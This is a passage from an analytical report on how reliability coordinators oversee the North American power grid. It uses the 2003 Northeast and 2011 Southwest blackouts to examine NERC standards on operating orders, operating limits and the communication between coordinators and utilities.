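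A mismatch between models may have contributed to the failure of PJM's last call. FirstEnergy rated the Sammis-Star line at 1,310 megavolt-amperes (MVA) for both normal and emergency operation. MISO, PJM and AEP used 950 MVA for normal operation and 1,076 MVA for emergencies. At a flow of 1,200 MVA, for example, PJM would have seen the line 12% over its emergency limit, while FirstEnergy would have seen it 8% under. A line's owner provides its rating, so everyone should have had FirstEnergy's figure. The task force could not establish when or why the ratings had changed, or why the others did not know.

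### A 350 MW cut that could not have worked

AEP and PJM did try to relieve the overload on the Star-South Canton line, which was above its normal rating and would have exceeded its emergency rating if Sammis-Star had failed. At 15:35 AEP asked PJM to prepare a 350 MW cut in power sales, using the industry's usual procedure for curtailing trades. The overload had surprised both organisations because their earlier contingency analysis covered too few of FirstEnergy's lines to predict it. They also did not know that Hanna-Juniper had tripped three minutes before AEP's request.

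Most cuts under this procedure were between 25 and 50 MW, so the operators wanted to find out why this request was for 350 MW before going ahead. They were still discussing it when Star-South Canton failed at 15:41.

The delay probably made little difference, because the cut would hardly have helped. A curtailment of this kind usually takes effect 30 to 60 minutes after the coordinator issues it. More importantly, little of the power on the overloaded line came from trades passing through Ohio. Most of it went to local customers, partly to replace the output of Eastlake 5, a 597 MW generator near Cleveland that had tripped at 13:31. NERC's calculator for estimating how each sale affects each line was fully available that afternoon. When the task force's investigators later used it, they found that the sales across Ohio had a minimal effect on the overloaded lines. They concluded that only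 substantial load shedding by FirstEnergy around Cleveland could have brought the flows down.

AEP and PJM therefore had a procedure that worked across the boundary but addressed the wrong cause, and they had no procedure for the remedy that might have worked. Around 15:50 they were discussing emergency conditions but found no practical way to relieve the overloads on the other side. NERC's policies required coordinators to develop plans together when conditions in one area threatened another, but did not specify the details. PJM and MISO had not agreed on when and how to respond if one of them saw a violation in the other's area. NERC listed the lack of an agreement as one of seven violations of its policies, although the policy was too vague for the investigators to say exactly what the coordinators had violated.

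### Could load shedding have stopped it?

The investigators simulated two moments when FirstEnergy could have disconnected customers, just before Star-South Canton failed at 15:41 and just before Sammis-Star failed at 16:05:57. They looked at the loading of the line about to fail and the voltage at the Star substation, where they considered 95% of nominal the lowest appropriate level.

| Cut in the Cleveland-Akron area | Voltage at Star | Loading |
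|---|---|---|
| Before 15:41: none | 91.7% | Star-South Canton at 91% of its emergency rating |
| Before 15:41: 500 MW | 95.6% | 87% |
| Before 15:41: 1,000 MW | 96.6% | 81% |
| Before 16:05:57: none | 90.8% | Sammis-Star at 120% of its rating |
| Before 16:05:57: 1,500 MW | 95.9% | 101% |

The Cleveland-Akron area was using about 6,700 MW that afternoon, so a cut of 500 MW would have been about 7% of its demand, and a cut of 1,500 MW about 22%. The blackout eventually disconnected 40 times as much demand as the larger cut would have.

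The early cut in load might not have saved the Star-South Canton line, which had already touched the tree twice and was within its emergency rating when it failed. But the investigators' modelling indicated that the cut would have prevented the later loss of Sammis-Star, which mattered more for the rest of the Northeast. The investigators also concluded that cutting 1,500 MW of load before 16:05:57 could have averted the blackout.

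Elsewhere in its report, the task force was less confident, writing that by 15:46, when the organisations involved had begun to realise the danger, it "may already have been too late" for even a large cut to make a difference. The simulated cut of 1,500 MW also left Sammis-Star at 101% of its rating, with no margin for another failure.

Shedding enough load would also have been difficult in practice. From 15:46, FirstEnergy would have had twenty minutes to disconnect more than a fifth of the area's demand, and it could operate few customer-load switches remotely. Its emergency plan was mainly for energy shortages, in which crews go out and rotate outages among groups of customers. It had no automatic scheme to shed load when voltage fell. A cut of 500 MW before 15:41 looks more feasible, but nobody at FirstEnergy knew then that there was an emergency.

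### MISO's authority over FirstEnergy

PJM was not the coordinator for FirstEnergy's Ohio control area, so it could warn the operators there but not command them. MISO was their coordinator, but on August 14 FirstEnergy had not signed MISO's Transmission Owners Agreement and did not operate under MISO's tariff. The task force concluded that MISO therefore lacked the authority that NERC's policy required a coordinator to have. It still held that MISO should have issued directives to FirstEnergy before the cascade to return the grid to a safe state.

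The two statements are consistent if we separate MISO's duty to give an order from FirstEnergy's duty to obey it. NERC's policies gave coordinators the responsibility and the authority to order emergency measures, up to load shedding. But those policies did not yet have the force of law, and FirstEnergy had not accepted a contract with MISO that could have obliged it to comply. MISO could have given the order, but it's unclear what it could have done if FirstEnergy had refused.

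FERC could not easily fix this because it had only limited power to require MISO to have more authority over its members. MISO's everyday work also gave it little practice in giving orders. According to the task force, MISO's main tasks as FirstEnergy's coordinator were to arrange curtailments, manage congestion that allowed more time to respond than operators had on August 14, and provide assistance "as requested", but FirstEnergy did not request any.

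### Better sight or clearer power?

NERC's own final report, published in July 2004, counted a deficiency as a cause only if the blackout would not have happened without it. Three failures by the coordinators met this test: MISO used outdated information for real-time monitoring, it had not linked critical lines to its state estimator, and it had no effective procedure with PJM for violations near their boundary. Disagreement about the coordinators' authority appears only in a separate list of "other deficiencies", which suggests that the coordinators' limited view of the grid mattered more than uncertainty about their authority.

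The timing supports this for the first half of the critical hour. Besides the state estimator, MISO had a simpler program that monitored selected groups of lines, but it took its outage information from the same NERC database that had failed to show the loss of Stuart-Atlanta. NERC found that with current information, this program would have shown by 15:10 that the loss of Hanna-Juniper would overload another line. Hanna-Juniper failed 22 minutes later. During those 22 minutes, stronger legal powers would not have helped MISO, because it did not know it needed to act. FirstEnergy likewise never used its undisputed power over its own customers' supply because it did not know it needed to.

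The missing procedure is harder to accept as a necessary cause. NERC dates PJM's awareness of a possible overload on Sammis-Star to 15:48. If the task force's more cautious statement is right, it may already have been too late by then. Even a perfect procedure would have left only 18 minutes for PJM to convince MISO, for MISO to instruct FirstEnergy, and for FirstEnergy to find 1,500 MW of load that it could disconnect.

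However, a test of this kind is likely to understate the importance of authority. MISO gave no order that afternoon, so FirstEnergy had none to refuse, and the test can't detect a weakness in a power that nobody tried to use. If MISO's software had worked at 15:10, MISO would have phoned FirstEnergy with a warning that contradicted what FirstEnergy's operators believed. AEP made similar calls at 14:32 and 15:19, and FirstEnergy did not believe them. A warning works only if the recipient believes it, but a binding order to reduce the flow could have worked even if FirstEnergy's operators had still thought their grid was fine.

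An organisation's authority may also affect how much it invests in monitoring. NERC found that MISO had delegated substantial parts of its oversight to the control areas and did not provide an adequate independent check. This is speculation, but a coordinator that expected to give orders would have had more reason to finish its state estimator.

MISO's first problem on August 14 was that it could not see the grid well enough, but more data alone would not have been enough. It would probably also have needed clearer authority to act. The task force reports that MISO's contingency analysis showed several hundred violations around 15:00, although this is hard to reconcile with its finding that the software was effectively out of service at the time. Some of the violations concerned FirstEnergy, and MISO's operators discussed those with PJM. An operator facing hundreds of warnings from a tool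 that everyone considers unfinished has little basis for cutting off part of Cleveland.

### Rules for the seam since then

MISO and PJM have since worked under a joint operating agreement, which provides for the exchange of operating data and the coordinated management of flows near their boundary. NERC's standards also became binding, and utilities now have a legal duty to obey their coordinator in most circumstances. Several requirements in the consolidated standards that NERC filed in 2015 correspond closely to failures in 2003:

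| Failure in 2003 | Requirement in the 2015 standards |
|---|---|
| MISO did not warn other coordinators, and PJM had no clear way to raise a violation in MISO's area | A coordinator must notify other affected coordinators, as set out in its operating plan, of actual or expected violations in its wide area |
| Operators used different ratings for Sammis-Star | Where operating limits differ, a transmission operator must use the most restrictive one |
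| FirstEnergy ran no contingency analysis after losing Eastlake 5 or Harding-Chamberlin | Coordinators and transmission operators must each ensure an assessment of real-time conditions at least every 30 minutes |
| FirstEnergy did not tell MISO that its alarms had failed | A transmission operator must report unplanned outages of monitoring equipment lasting 30 minutes or more |

The requirement about differing limits is a sensible way to close a model seam quickly. During an emergency, operators use the lower limit and settle later whose was right, though this sometimes restricts a line that could have carried more.

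The two 30-minute periods would have helped less on August 14. An operator who completed an assessment at 15:04 could have waited until 15:34 for the next one, and by then the Harding-Chamberlin and Hanna-Juniper lines were out of service. A company also can't report an alarm failure until somebody in the control room notices it.

NERC's *Standard IRO-014-3* covers disputes between coordinators. If a coordinator identifies an emergency in its area and other affected coordinators disagree, the coordinator that identified it must develop an action plan. During the disagreement, coordinators must operate as though the emergency exists, and NERC requires evidence that they did. *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard IRO-014-3* (2019), NERC's explanatory note, adds that "emergency" replaced an older technical term because it is more inclusive, so the rule should apply in more situations.

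The rule reverses the default of 2003. When PJM's and MISO's figures for Sammis-Star did not match, they wondered whether a failed line had returned to service. Under the present rule, if either had declared an emergency, both would have had to assume the worse case. A coordinator with bad data can therefore make its neighbours respond to an emergency that does not exist, but they can correct an unnecessary change in generation within the hour, which they could not do with a cascade.

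The rule applies only between coordinators, so it would not have settled the disagreement between AEP and FirstEnergy over Star-South Canton. Also, under the rule a coordinator writes the plan when it finds an emergency in its own area, but the overload PJM saw in 2003, on Sammis-Star, was in MISO's area. PJM might have declared an emergency of its own over Star-South Canton, since AEP owned part of that line. Otherwise it could only have notified MISO, and the outcome would have depended on whether MISO could get FirstEnergy to act.

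## The power to give orders to other utilities

In 2003 MISO had no contract that obliged FirstEnergy to obey it. Today a utility's duty to obey comes from a short NERC standard, IRO-001-4. In the text that NERC (2015) submitted to FERC, the standard has three requirements:

- The coordinator must act "to address the reliability" of its area, either through direct actions or by issuing operating instructions.
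- Transmission operators, balancing authorities, generator operators (which run power plants) and distribution providers (which run the local wires) must comply. The only exceptions are instructions that they cannot physically carry out, or that would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements.
- A company that cannot carry out an instruction must tell the coordinator.

NERC's board adopted this version in November 2014, and FERC approved it a year later in *Order No. 817* (2015). It is still in force, according to a notice FERC (2026) published in March. FERC counts 12 coordinators in the United States.

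### Three requirements and four kinds of exception

The coordinator's power is also a duty, so a coordinator that sees a danger and gives no order violates the standard. NERC considered stricter wording in an August 2014 draft, which required the coordinator to act "to ensure the reliability" of its area. Under that wording, an auditor might have treated a blackout as proof of a violation even if the coordinator had done everything right. This may be why the final text uses "address" instead.

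The exceptions cover problems that the coordinator often can't know about. A plant may be unable to raise its output because a pump has failed. A repair crew may be working on the line that the coordinator wants to energise. An order might push a transformer beyond what its owner's equipment rules allow, or make a plant breach its operating licence. In all these cases, the coordinator needs to hear about the problem quickly so that it can try something else, which is the reason the 2005 version of the standard gave for requiring an immediate report.

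NERC grades violations on a four-level scale, from lower to severe. It grades any violation of IRO-001-4's three requirements as severe, including a refusal to follow an order.

### What a coordinator can order

IRO-001-4 contains no list of permitted orders. Their range follows from the definition of an operating instruction, which FERC (2015) approved in its Order No. 808. It is a command from real-time operating staff to "change or preserve the state, status, output, or input" of equipment on the main grid. The 2005 version was more concrete. It required coordinators to document that they could redirect generation, reconfigure lines, manage power sales and reduce demand. In rough order of severity, the options are:

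| Order | Who carries it out | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Raise or lower a generator's output | Generator operator | Whoever pays for the more expensive power |
| Switch a line or transformer on or off | Transmission operator | Often nobody, though other lines take on the power |
| Postpone or cancel planned maintenance | Transmission operator or generator operator | The owner, which has to reschedule the work |
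| Cut a sale of power between areas | Balancing authorities on both sides | The buyer and the seller |
| Disconnect customers | Transmission operator or distribution provider | The customers |

The word "preserve" in the definition covers orders to leave equipment as it is, including orders to put off maintenance. In the earlier example, operators had to replace 100 MW of the city's imports to prepare for the loss of line A. Suppose C's owner wants to take C out for repairs. If A then failed, B would have to carry all the imports, and B's emergency rating is 660 MW. To prepare for that, operators would have to cut imports from 1,200 to 660 MW, a reduction of 540 MW instead of 100. An order to postpone the repairs therefore avoids the need to run another 440 MW of local generation or, if the city has no spare plants, to disconnect 440 MW of customers' demand.

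A coordinator does not have to try these measures one after another. Cutting a sale is milder than disconnecting customers but slower, so a coordinator with little time may have to go straight to load shedding. The 2005 version required the coordinator to act without delay, and always within 30 minutes.

In 2005, the list of companies that had to obey a coordinator included power traders and the companies that sold transmission service. NERC has since removed both because its model of the industry no longer listed them among the companies a coordinator directs. To stop a trade, a coordinator now has to go through the balancing authorities, which can remove the sale from their schedules.

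### How an order is given

Most coordinators cannot open a circuit breaker or start a generator themselves, so they usually phone someone who can. An order to shed load may go to a transmission operator, which instructs a distribution provider, whose staff disconnect the customers. Each step takes time and gives someone a chance to mishear a number.

NERC's *Operating Personnel Communications Protocols* (COM-002-4) requires three-part communication for such calls. Suppose a coordinator's operator tells a power plant to raise unit 2 by 100 MW. The plant's operator repeats the instruction, though not necessarily word for word. The coordinator's operator then confirms the repetition if it was correct, or reissues the instruction if it was not. If the plant doesn't answer or doesn't understand, the coordinator has to try something else.

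Companies must also settle in advance what to call the lines that connect them and when an instruction must include a time. They must use English unless they agree on another language. Operators need training in the protocol before they issue their first instruction, and every company that issues instructions must check at least once a year whether its staff follow it. *Communications*, part of the switching manual of Snohomish PUD, a public utility in Washington State, adds the 24-hour clock, a phonetic alphabet and a rule that speakers give their names.

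According to FERC, NERC intended these rules to meet a recommendation from the inquiry into the 2003 blackout to tighten communication, especially in emergencies. NERC treats every failure to use three-part communication in an emergency as a violation, but enforces the rule more flexibly at other times.

Some in the industry thought this too rigid. In comments that NERC (2013) collected on a draft, one respondent argued that labelling an order as a directive and having it repeated could "further exacerbate a tenuous operating condition". That could happen when an operator has a dozen calls to make, but repeating a sentence takes a few seconds, and carrying out a misheard order could do far more harm.

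A weaker rule applies to orders sent to many companies at once. The sender only has to verify that at least one company received the message. If a coordinator asks ten utilities to cut 50 MW each and one confirms, the coordinator has satisfied the protocol but has confirmation for only 50 of the 500 MW. It still has to watch the power flows to find out whether the others acted.

### Advice, orders and control

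Only a command counts as an operating instruction. The definition explicitly excludes general information and discussion of possible options. By this definition, the calls in which AEP, PJM and MISO told FirstEnergy about its failing lines in 2003 were not orders. They were closer to advice, which a utility may ignore. A coordinator that wants a utility to comply must therefore make clear that it is giving a command.

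For years it was unclear which commands were binding. The 2005 standard required utilities to comply with "directives" but did not define the word. According to Balch & Bingham (2012), the ISO/RTO Council, which represents system and market operators, asked NERC in October 2009 whether "directives" in the communication standard included routine instructions or only those given in actual or expected emergencies.

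NERC's first solution was a special class of command, the "Reliability Directive". In a December 2011 draft of IRO-001, NERC described the coordinator's authority as a power to prevent emergencies, instability and cascading. FERC objected in 2013 that directives should be mandatory at all times, including when a coordinator decides to change or maintain the state of a single line. NERC then replaced the special class with the broader "operating instruction".

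FERC had the better argument, because under the N-1 criterion a coordinator may have to give orders before anything has failed, when a utility could honestly say that there is no emergency. A special class of command may also encourage operators to wait. One comment in a NERC document (2013) warned that, before taking the required action, operators might second-guess whether a formal directive would follow.

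Giving an order also differs from taking control. IRO-001-4 allows the coordinator to act directly, which makes sense where it also runs the balancing area, as in New York, but the standard doesn't require a utility to hand over control of its equipment. If a utility refuses an order, the coordinator can repeat it or ask someone else, such as a power plant on the other side of the overloaded line, for a different remedy. The people who operate the equipment know its condition and can stop before they injure someone, but the coordinator has to depend on their cooperation in an emergency.

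### From contracts to law

Before 2005, a coordinator's authority rested on contracts and NERC policies, and NERC later described compliance with its old operating guidelines as "strongly encouraged yet ultimately voluntary". The first version of IRO-001, which took effect in April 2005, still reflected this voluntary approach. In it, NERC told utilities to comply with directives but listed only coordinators and regional organisations as subject to the standard. The standard's scale of violations covered coordinators that lacked authority or could not document it, but not utilities that refused an order.

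The next version, dated January 2007 in the copy used in British Columbia, closed this gap. NERC now also listed the recipients of directives and assigned the highest level of non-compliance to any that refused one without a valid reason. Coordinators could still prove their authority with signed agreements, job descriptions or a letter from a company officer.

In August 2005, the Energy Policy Act added section 215 to the Federal Power Act, requiring all users, owners and operators of the main grid in the United States to follow the standards FERC approves. In July 2006, FERC certified NERC to write and enforce those standards. A utility now has to obey its coordinator whether or not the two have signed a contract.

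The power to give orders does not allow the coordinator to punish anyone. In the United States, penalties are up to NERC, its regional bodies and FERC. The threat of a later penalty makes utilities more likely to comply, but no official can impose a penalty during the phone call in which the coordinator gives the order.

In Canada, the duty comes from each province's law. IRO-001-4 became mandatory in British Columbia on October 1, 2017. The New Brunswick Energy and Utilities Board's *Reliability Standards* gives the same date for New Brunswick's edition.

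### Whose interest comes first

Rule R9 of the 2005 version required the coordinator to act in the interests of reliability for its whole area and the interconnection "before the interests of any other entity". IRO-001-4 has no such rule and mentions only the reliability of the coordinator's own area.

NERC's board removed R9 and five other requirements from a new version of the standard in August 2012, and gave no reason in the version history. NERC withdrew that version while FERC was still considering it, so it never took effect, and R9 remained binding until IRO-001-4 replaced the older version.

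R9 did not clearly require a coordinator to disconnect 200 MW of demand in its own area, even if doing so would save 2,000 MW in a neighbouring area, because it named the area and the interconnection together without ranking them. It ranked both above individual companies, so it was probably more useful against a coordinator that wanted to spare a favoured utility than against one that put its own region first.

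Other standards now cover part of what R9 covered. IRO-014-3 is meant to stop one coordinator's operations from harming another's area, and IRO-009-2 requires coordinators to act when a violation could endanger the wider interconnection. But these standards apply only to particular situations. An operator who had to choose between a powerful member company and the whole region could have cited R9, and IRO-001-4 has no equally direct provision.

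### When the utility thinks the order is wrong

Disagreeing with an order does not exempt a utility from following it. Suppose B's owner has raised the line's emergency rating from 660 to 750 MW, but the coordinator's software still has the old figure. The coordinator predicts that B would carry 720 MW if A were lost, and orders the city's utility to disconnect 100 MW of demand. The utility knows about the new rating and considers the order pointless. It can say so, and a sensible coordinator would check, but if the coordinator insists, the utility must comply.

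The 2003 blackout supports this rule, because a right to refuse orders over a disagreement would have let FirstEnergy refuse them based on its mistaken view of its own grid. An unnecessary cut of 100 MW hurts the affected customers, but operators can reverse it as soon as somebody corrects the rating.

The rule looks less convincing when an order creates the danger. Suppose C is out of service, but the coordinator's model still shows it as connected. A needs urgent repairs, so the coordinator reduces the city's imports to 1,100 MW and then orders A's owner to switch it off. The model now shows B carrying 660 MW and C carrying 440 MW, both within their ratings, but B is actually carrying all 1,100 MW and will soon fail.

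None of the exceptions to the duty to obey helps here, so avoiding the mistake depends on the accuracy of the coordinator's wide-area view. Switching off A is physically possible and violates no requirement that applies to A. B's owner could cite an equipment limit but did not receive the order. C's owner knows that C is out but may not know about the order. Three-part communication doesn't catch the mistake either, because A's owner can correctly repeat a wrong order.

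A utility that refuses an order must later produce the safety, equipment, regulatory or legal requirement it relied on. Its engineers' opinion is not enough. During the event, the coordinator can rarely check whether a crew is on the line or a transformer is at its limit. A refusal on safety grounds therefore stands at the time, and NERC can examine only afterwards whether it was justified. This is a reasonable compromise, because the alternative is to let a distant control room overrule a warning that someone might die.

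### When the coordinator also runs the market

Many coordinators also run the power market, so their orders affect prices there. Suppose the plants in the example city produce power for $90 per megawatt-hour, while imports cost $40. An order to replace 100 MW of imports with local power for three hours shifts 300 megawatt-hours to the city's plants and raises the cost of supplying the city by $15,000. The city's plants sell $27,000 more power, and generators elsewhere lose $12,000 in sales.

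If the coordinator gives no order, customers save $15,000 and most likely nothing happens, because line A is unlikely to fail in any given three hours. An organisation that also wants to show low prices may be tempted to take that risk too often. It could also give unnecessary orders that happen to benefit influential members.

A market operator that owns no plants earns none of this money. The conflict of interest is greater when a utility coordinates the region where it sells power. The Tennessee Valley Authority, for example, is a coordinator that owns power plants. Such a coordinator could protect a line by reducing a competitor's output instead of its own, and it might be hard to prove that the choice was unfair.

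In the standard's 2005 statement of purpose, NERC called for standards of conduct so that coordinators would not favour one market participant over another. IRO-001-4 omits both that sentence and R9. Other rules still apply, such as FERC's Order No. 2000, which requires regional transmission organisations to be independent of the companies that trade in their markets. But a check of a coordinator's compliance with IRO-001-4 alone no longer has to cover whether it treated companies fairly.

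Separating the two jobs would remove some of the temptation, but it would also create another boundary, with one organisation setting generators' output for the lowest cost and another phoning to change it. A combined organisation can enter the limit on line B into its market software, which then finds the cheapest plants that keep the line within that limit. For routine problems this is faster than phone calls, and it leaves less room for favouritism because the same calculation applies to every plant. The conflict matters more in unusual situations, when an operator has to use judgement.

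### What the records can prove

The main safeguard against bad orders and unjustified refusals is a record of what people said and did. Coordinators and the companies they direct must keep voice recordings for 90 days and documents for 12 months. FERC estimates that the paperwork under IRO-001-4 takes only 24 hours a year for a coordinator, 12 for a transmission operator and 4 for most others.

IRO-001-4 requires a coordinator to be able to prove that it acted, but not that an order was necessary or that a milder one would have failed. The records are therefore better evidence of inaction than of unnecessary orders. Failing to give a needed order is a severe violation, while giving an unnecessary one does not violate this standard. These rules favour giving too many orders, but a coordinator that disconnects customers can expect to have to justify itself in public, as MISO did after the Louisiana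 power cuts of May 2025.

Ninety days is also a short time to keep recordings. After a major blackout, NERC can tell companies to keep them longer. But a questionable order that causes no blackout may go unnoticed until a routine audit, which the version of IRO-001 used in British Columbia in 2007 provided for only every three years. By then, auditors might have a line in a logbook but no recording of the call. Companies already have to record or document these conversations, so keeping the recordings until the next audit would add little cost.

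## Operating limits and the time allowed to correct them: the blackout of September 2011

IRO-001-4 requires a coordinator to act to protect its area's reliability but doesn't specify how much danger requires action. In practice, operators rely on operating limits, which give them a number to compare with the current state of the grid and, in the most dangerous cases, a deadline for getting back within the limit.

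This did not work in the Southwest on September 8, 2011, when a cascade cut off 2.7 million customers in 11 minutes. The western coordinator gave no order during that time, although it had the legal authority that MISO lacked in 2003 and could see more of the grid than any utility. The limits it was watching had shown no problem beforehand because they were wrong.

### Ordinary limits and dangerous ones

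NERC's current definition of a system operating limit took effect on April 1, 2024, according to ReliabilityFirst's *System Operating Limits* (2023). The definition, which comes from NERC's *Project 2015-09 Establish and Communicate System Operating Limits* (2018), covers all facility ratings, system voltage limits and stability limits that apply to a specified grid configuration and that operators use to assess the grid's state before and after a contingency. A facility rating is the most a piece of equipment can carry. A stability limit is the point beyond which a disturbance could make voltage collapse or generators fall out of step.

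Under the older definition, a limit was the single value that satisfied the most restrictive of the applicable criteria. For the example city with three import lines, that value was 1,100 MW of imports, because if the city imported more, losing line A would push line B above its 660 MW emergency rating. Under the new definition, B's rating is itself a limit, and operators check whether B would stay within it after each simulated loss.

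An interconnection reliability operating limit (IROL) is a system operating limit whose violation could lead to instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading outages that harm the reliability of the main grid. Suppose relays disconnect line B at 700 MW. If the city imports 1,150 MW and A fails, B carries 690 MW and overheats, but operators have some time to respond. If the city imports 1,200 MW and A fails, B carries 720 MW and the relays disconnect it. Line C then has to carry all 1,200 MW, twice its rating, and fails too. The ordinary limit on imports is 1,100 MW, but above about 1,167 MW the loss of A starts a cascade. If that cascade could spread beyond the city, 1,167 MW is an IROL.

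FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Interconnection Reliability Operating Limits* (Federal Register, 2011) describes who is responsible for which limits. Transmission operators set the ordinary limits in their areas, using a method written by the coordinator, and are primarily responsible for staying within them. The coordinator is ultimately responsible for IROLs. It can assign tasks to transmission operators, but NERC penalises the coordinator if nobody carries them out. The coordinator must check the next day's plans and real-time conditions against its IROLs.

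Each IROL also has a maximum violation time, called Tv. In NERC's definition, reproduced in ps-wiki's *Interconnection Reliability Operating Limit*, Tv is the longest that operators can violate the limit before the risk to the interconnection or to another coordinator's area "becomes greater than acceptable". Tv cannot exceed 30 minutes.

A grid that exceeds an IROL may look normal, because nothing has failed yet. The longer it stays over the limit, the more likely the critical element is to fail during that time. Suppose the critical line fails twice a year on average, at random times. The chance that it fails in any given half hour is about 1 in 8,760, but over 100 hours it is about 1 in 44. A deadline limits the time at risk without forcing operators to cut off customers as soon as a flow is one megawatt too high.

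### From judgement to duty

Without an operating limit, an operator who wants to disconnect customers first has to decide that the grid is in danger, and then convince a utility that may see nothing wrong. The phone calls in Ohio in 2003 show how long this can take. A limit lets engineers make most of these judgments in advance, when they have time to disagree, so that during an emergency the operator only has to compare a reading with the limit.

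Once a flow exceeds an IROL, the coordinator must act but can choose how. A rule cited by the inquiry into the 2011 blackout required coordinators to relieve such violations without delay, within 30 minutes at most, and to be able to use all resources, including load shedding. An auditor can later check the flow, the limit and how long the violation lasted.

The coordinator has no such duty if nobody has identified the limit. In March 2011, FERC approved changes that no longer required coordinators to monitor and analyse limits other than IROLs. NERC had argued that two organisations should not have the same primary responsibility, though coordinators would still watch some ordinary limits. FERC asked NERC to look again at ordinary limits that affect the wider grid.

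This may have been a reasonable division of labour elsewhere, but the western coordinator recognised no IROLs. Taken literally, the new rules would have left it with no limits it had to analyse. The inquiry cited an older rule for the coordinator's duties, so the change may have played no part in the blackout. But the change shows how much depended on someone deciding that a limit was an IROL.

### Every major flow within its limit

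Power reached San Diego through three parallel corridors. Arizona Public Service (APS) operated the main link in the southern corridor, the 500-kilovolt line from Hassayampa to North Gila. The northern corridor, Path 44, consisted of five 230-kilovolt lines that ran south from the San Onofre nuclear plant. The third corridor, between these two, was made up of the weaker networks of the Imperial Irrigation District (IID) and the Lower Colorado office (WALC) of the Western Area Power Administration, a federal power agency.

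At 15:25 Pacific time, two minutes before the first failure, the flows looked like this:

| Route | Flow (MW) | Limit (MW) | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassayampa-North Gila line | 1,397 | 1,800 | 78% |
| Path 44 | 1,302 | 2,200 | 59% |
| S Line, which connects the networks of San Diego and IID | 90 | 239 | 38% |
| All imports into San Diego Gas & Electric's area | 2,539 | 2,850 | 89% |

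These limits did not account for what would happen to two transformers at IID's Coachella Valley substation, which connected its 230-kilovolt and 92-kilovolt equipment. Each had a normal rating of 150 megavolt-amperes (MVA) and an emergency rating of 165. IID had set the relays to disconnect them at about 191 MVA, or 127% of the normal rating. When the Hassayampa-North Gila line was lost, about 12% of its power shifted to IID's 92-kilovolt network, which loaded both transformers to 130% of their normal rating.

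The main grid was generally defined as equipment operating at 100 kilovolts or more. One side of the transformers operated at 92 kilovolts, so neighbouring utilities and the coordinator did not study how an outside failure might overload the transformers. A draft study sponsored by the Mexican utility CFE had pointed to the problem in January 2011, and IID had received a copy.

IID also did not know that more than 600 MW of generation in Mexico was out of service for maintenance that day, although the coordinator and the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) did. Those plants would have reduced the load on IID's transformers. IID's study for September 8 used a model of a peak summer day, with the plants running, and did not show that losing the 500-kilovolt line would trip the transformers.

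### Eleven minutes

The blackout began with a mistake during routine switching. APS had sent a technician to isolate a capacitor bank, which increases the power a long line can carry. The control room operator gave him the steps by three-part communication, which worked as intended.

But while arranging help for a later step, the technician wrote the completion time of step 6 next to step 8 and continued with step 9, skipping the step that would have let current bypass the capacitors. When he began to open a switch, an electric arc formed and grew until two of the line's three phases came into contact. Automatic protection disconnected the line within 43 milliseconds.

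Most of its power moved to Path 44. An automatic scheme at San Onofre would cut San Diego off from the north if the total current on Path 44 stayed above 8,000 amps.

| Time | Event | Current on Path 44 (amps) |
|---|---|---|
| 15:27:39 | The Hassayampa-North Gila line trips | 5,900 |
| 15:28:16 | Both Coachella Valley transformers trip within a second of each other | 6,600 |
| 15:32:10 | IID's Ramon transformer trips, and voltage collapses in its northern network | Up to 7,800, then about 7,200 |
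| 15:35:40 | Two WALC transformers trip | 7,400 |
| 15:36:40 to 15:37:41 | More transformers and a power plant trip around Yuma | 7,800 |
| 15:37:55 | A 161-kilovolt line trips, leaving IID's southern network dependent on the S Line | 8,400 |
| 15:37:58 | An automatic scheme disconnects generators in Mexico | 9,500 |
| 15:38:02 | The same scheme disconnects the S Line | 8,700 |
| 15:38:21 | The San Onofre scheme separates San Diego from the north | None |

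The scheme that acted at 15:37:58 was meant to protect an IID transformer from overload. That transformer was at 38% of its normal rating, but the scheme disconnected 432 MW of generation that San Diego needed. In the inquiry's simulation, if the scheme had disconnected only the S Line, the current on Path 44 would have settled at about 7,730 amps and San Diego would probably have kept its power.

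After the separation, San Diego, Yuma and part of Baja California formed an electrical island with far too little generation. Automatic relays disconnected up to 75% of San Diego's demand within 1.3 seconds, but generators were also shutting down. By 15:38:38 the whole island had lost power. The utility in San Diego took 12 hours to restore power to all its customers. FERC's *Staff Report on the Arizona-Southern California Outages on September 8, 2011* (2012) called the blackout the largest power failure in California's history.

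### Why the coordinator gave no order

The Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC), the regional compliance body, was also the reliability coordinator at the time, though separate parts of the organisation did the two jobs. Its operator phoned APS promptly after the line failed. APS said it could restore the line within minutes, so the operator took no action on Path 44.

APS's estimate was wrong. With the line open, the difference in voltage angle between its two ends grew from 20 to about 72 degrees. A relay at North Gila prevented reconnection above 60 degrees, because closing a line across a large angle can damage generators and destabilise the grid. APS's operators could not see the angle when they made the estimate.

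WECC's operator noticed that the Coachella Valley transformers had tripped, but he was still focused on when the 500-kilovolt line would return to service. IID could not see in real time that this line had failed, and CAISO, the transmission operator for San Diego, could not see that IID's transformers had tripped. The coordinator could see both events, and this wider view is the main reason for having a coordinator.

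WECC had four reliability coordinator operators on duty, two in each of two offices, to oversee 53 transmission operators and 37 balancing authorities. In each office, one watched the grid in real time and the other ran studies. Their software sorted alarms into eight categories, and alarms in the two most important categories made a sound. After the first failure, so many alarms went off that the real-time operator struggled to decide which to look at. Utilities kept phoning to report problems or ask for information, and the operator at the study desk had to stop running studies to help.

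An engineer ran some of the studies instead, but only because the blackout happened in the afternoon. WECC had no engineers on duty late at night. Three seconds after the line failed, the load on the Coachella Valley transformers exceeded the maximum the metering could report, so neither IID nor the coordinator knew how overloaded the transformers were.

The inquiry questioned whether four operators were enough, but accepted that better tools or training might also solve the problem. More operators would have helped with the phones and alarms, but a fifth would not have known about the 8,000-amp threshold at San Onofre, because no organisation was monitoring it.

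CAISO was instead watching Path 44's limit of 2,500 MW, which applied when part of the southern corridor was out of service. It believed it had 30 minutes to get back below that limit. At 15:35 and 15:36 it ordered several small power plants to start, but they needed 10 to 20 minutes to do so, and San Diego had less than four minutes before it blacked out.

San Diego Gas & Electric later estimated that it could have disconnected about 240 MW of demand within two and a half minutes, but nobody told it to. The threshold of 8,000 amps corresponded to about 3,100 MW, so 240 MW is roughly 600 amps. Subtracting this from the 8,700 amps that remained after the S Line tripped leaves about 8,100, slightly above the threshold. This rough calculation suggests that a somewhat larger cut in the first few minutes might have prevented the blackout in San Diego. To order one, somebody would have had to know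 that the real limit was 8,000 amps and that they would not have half an hour to correct a violation.

### The warning 44 minutes earlier

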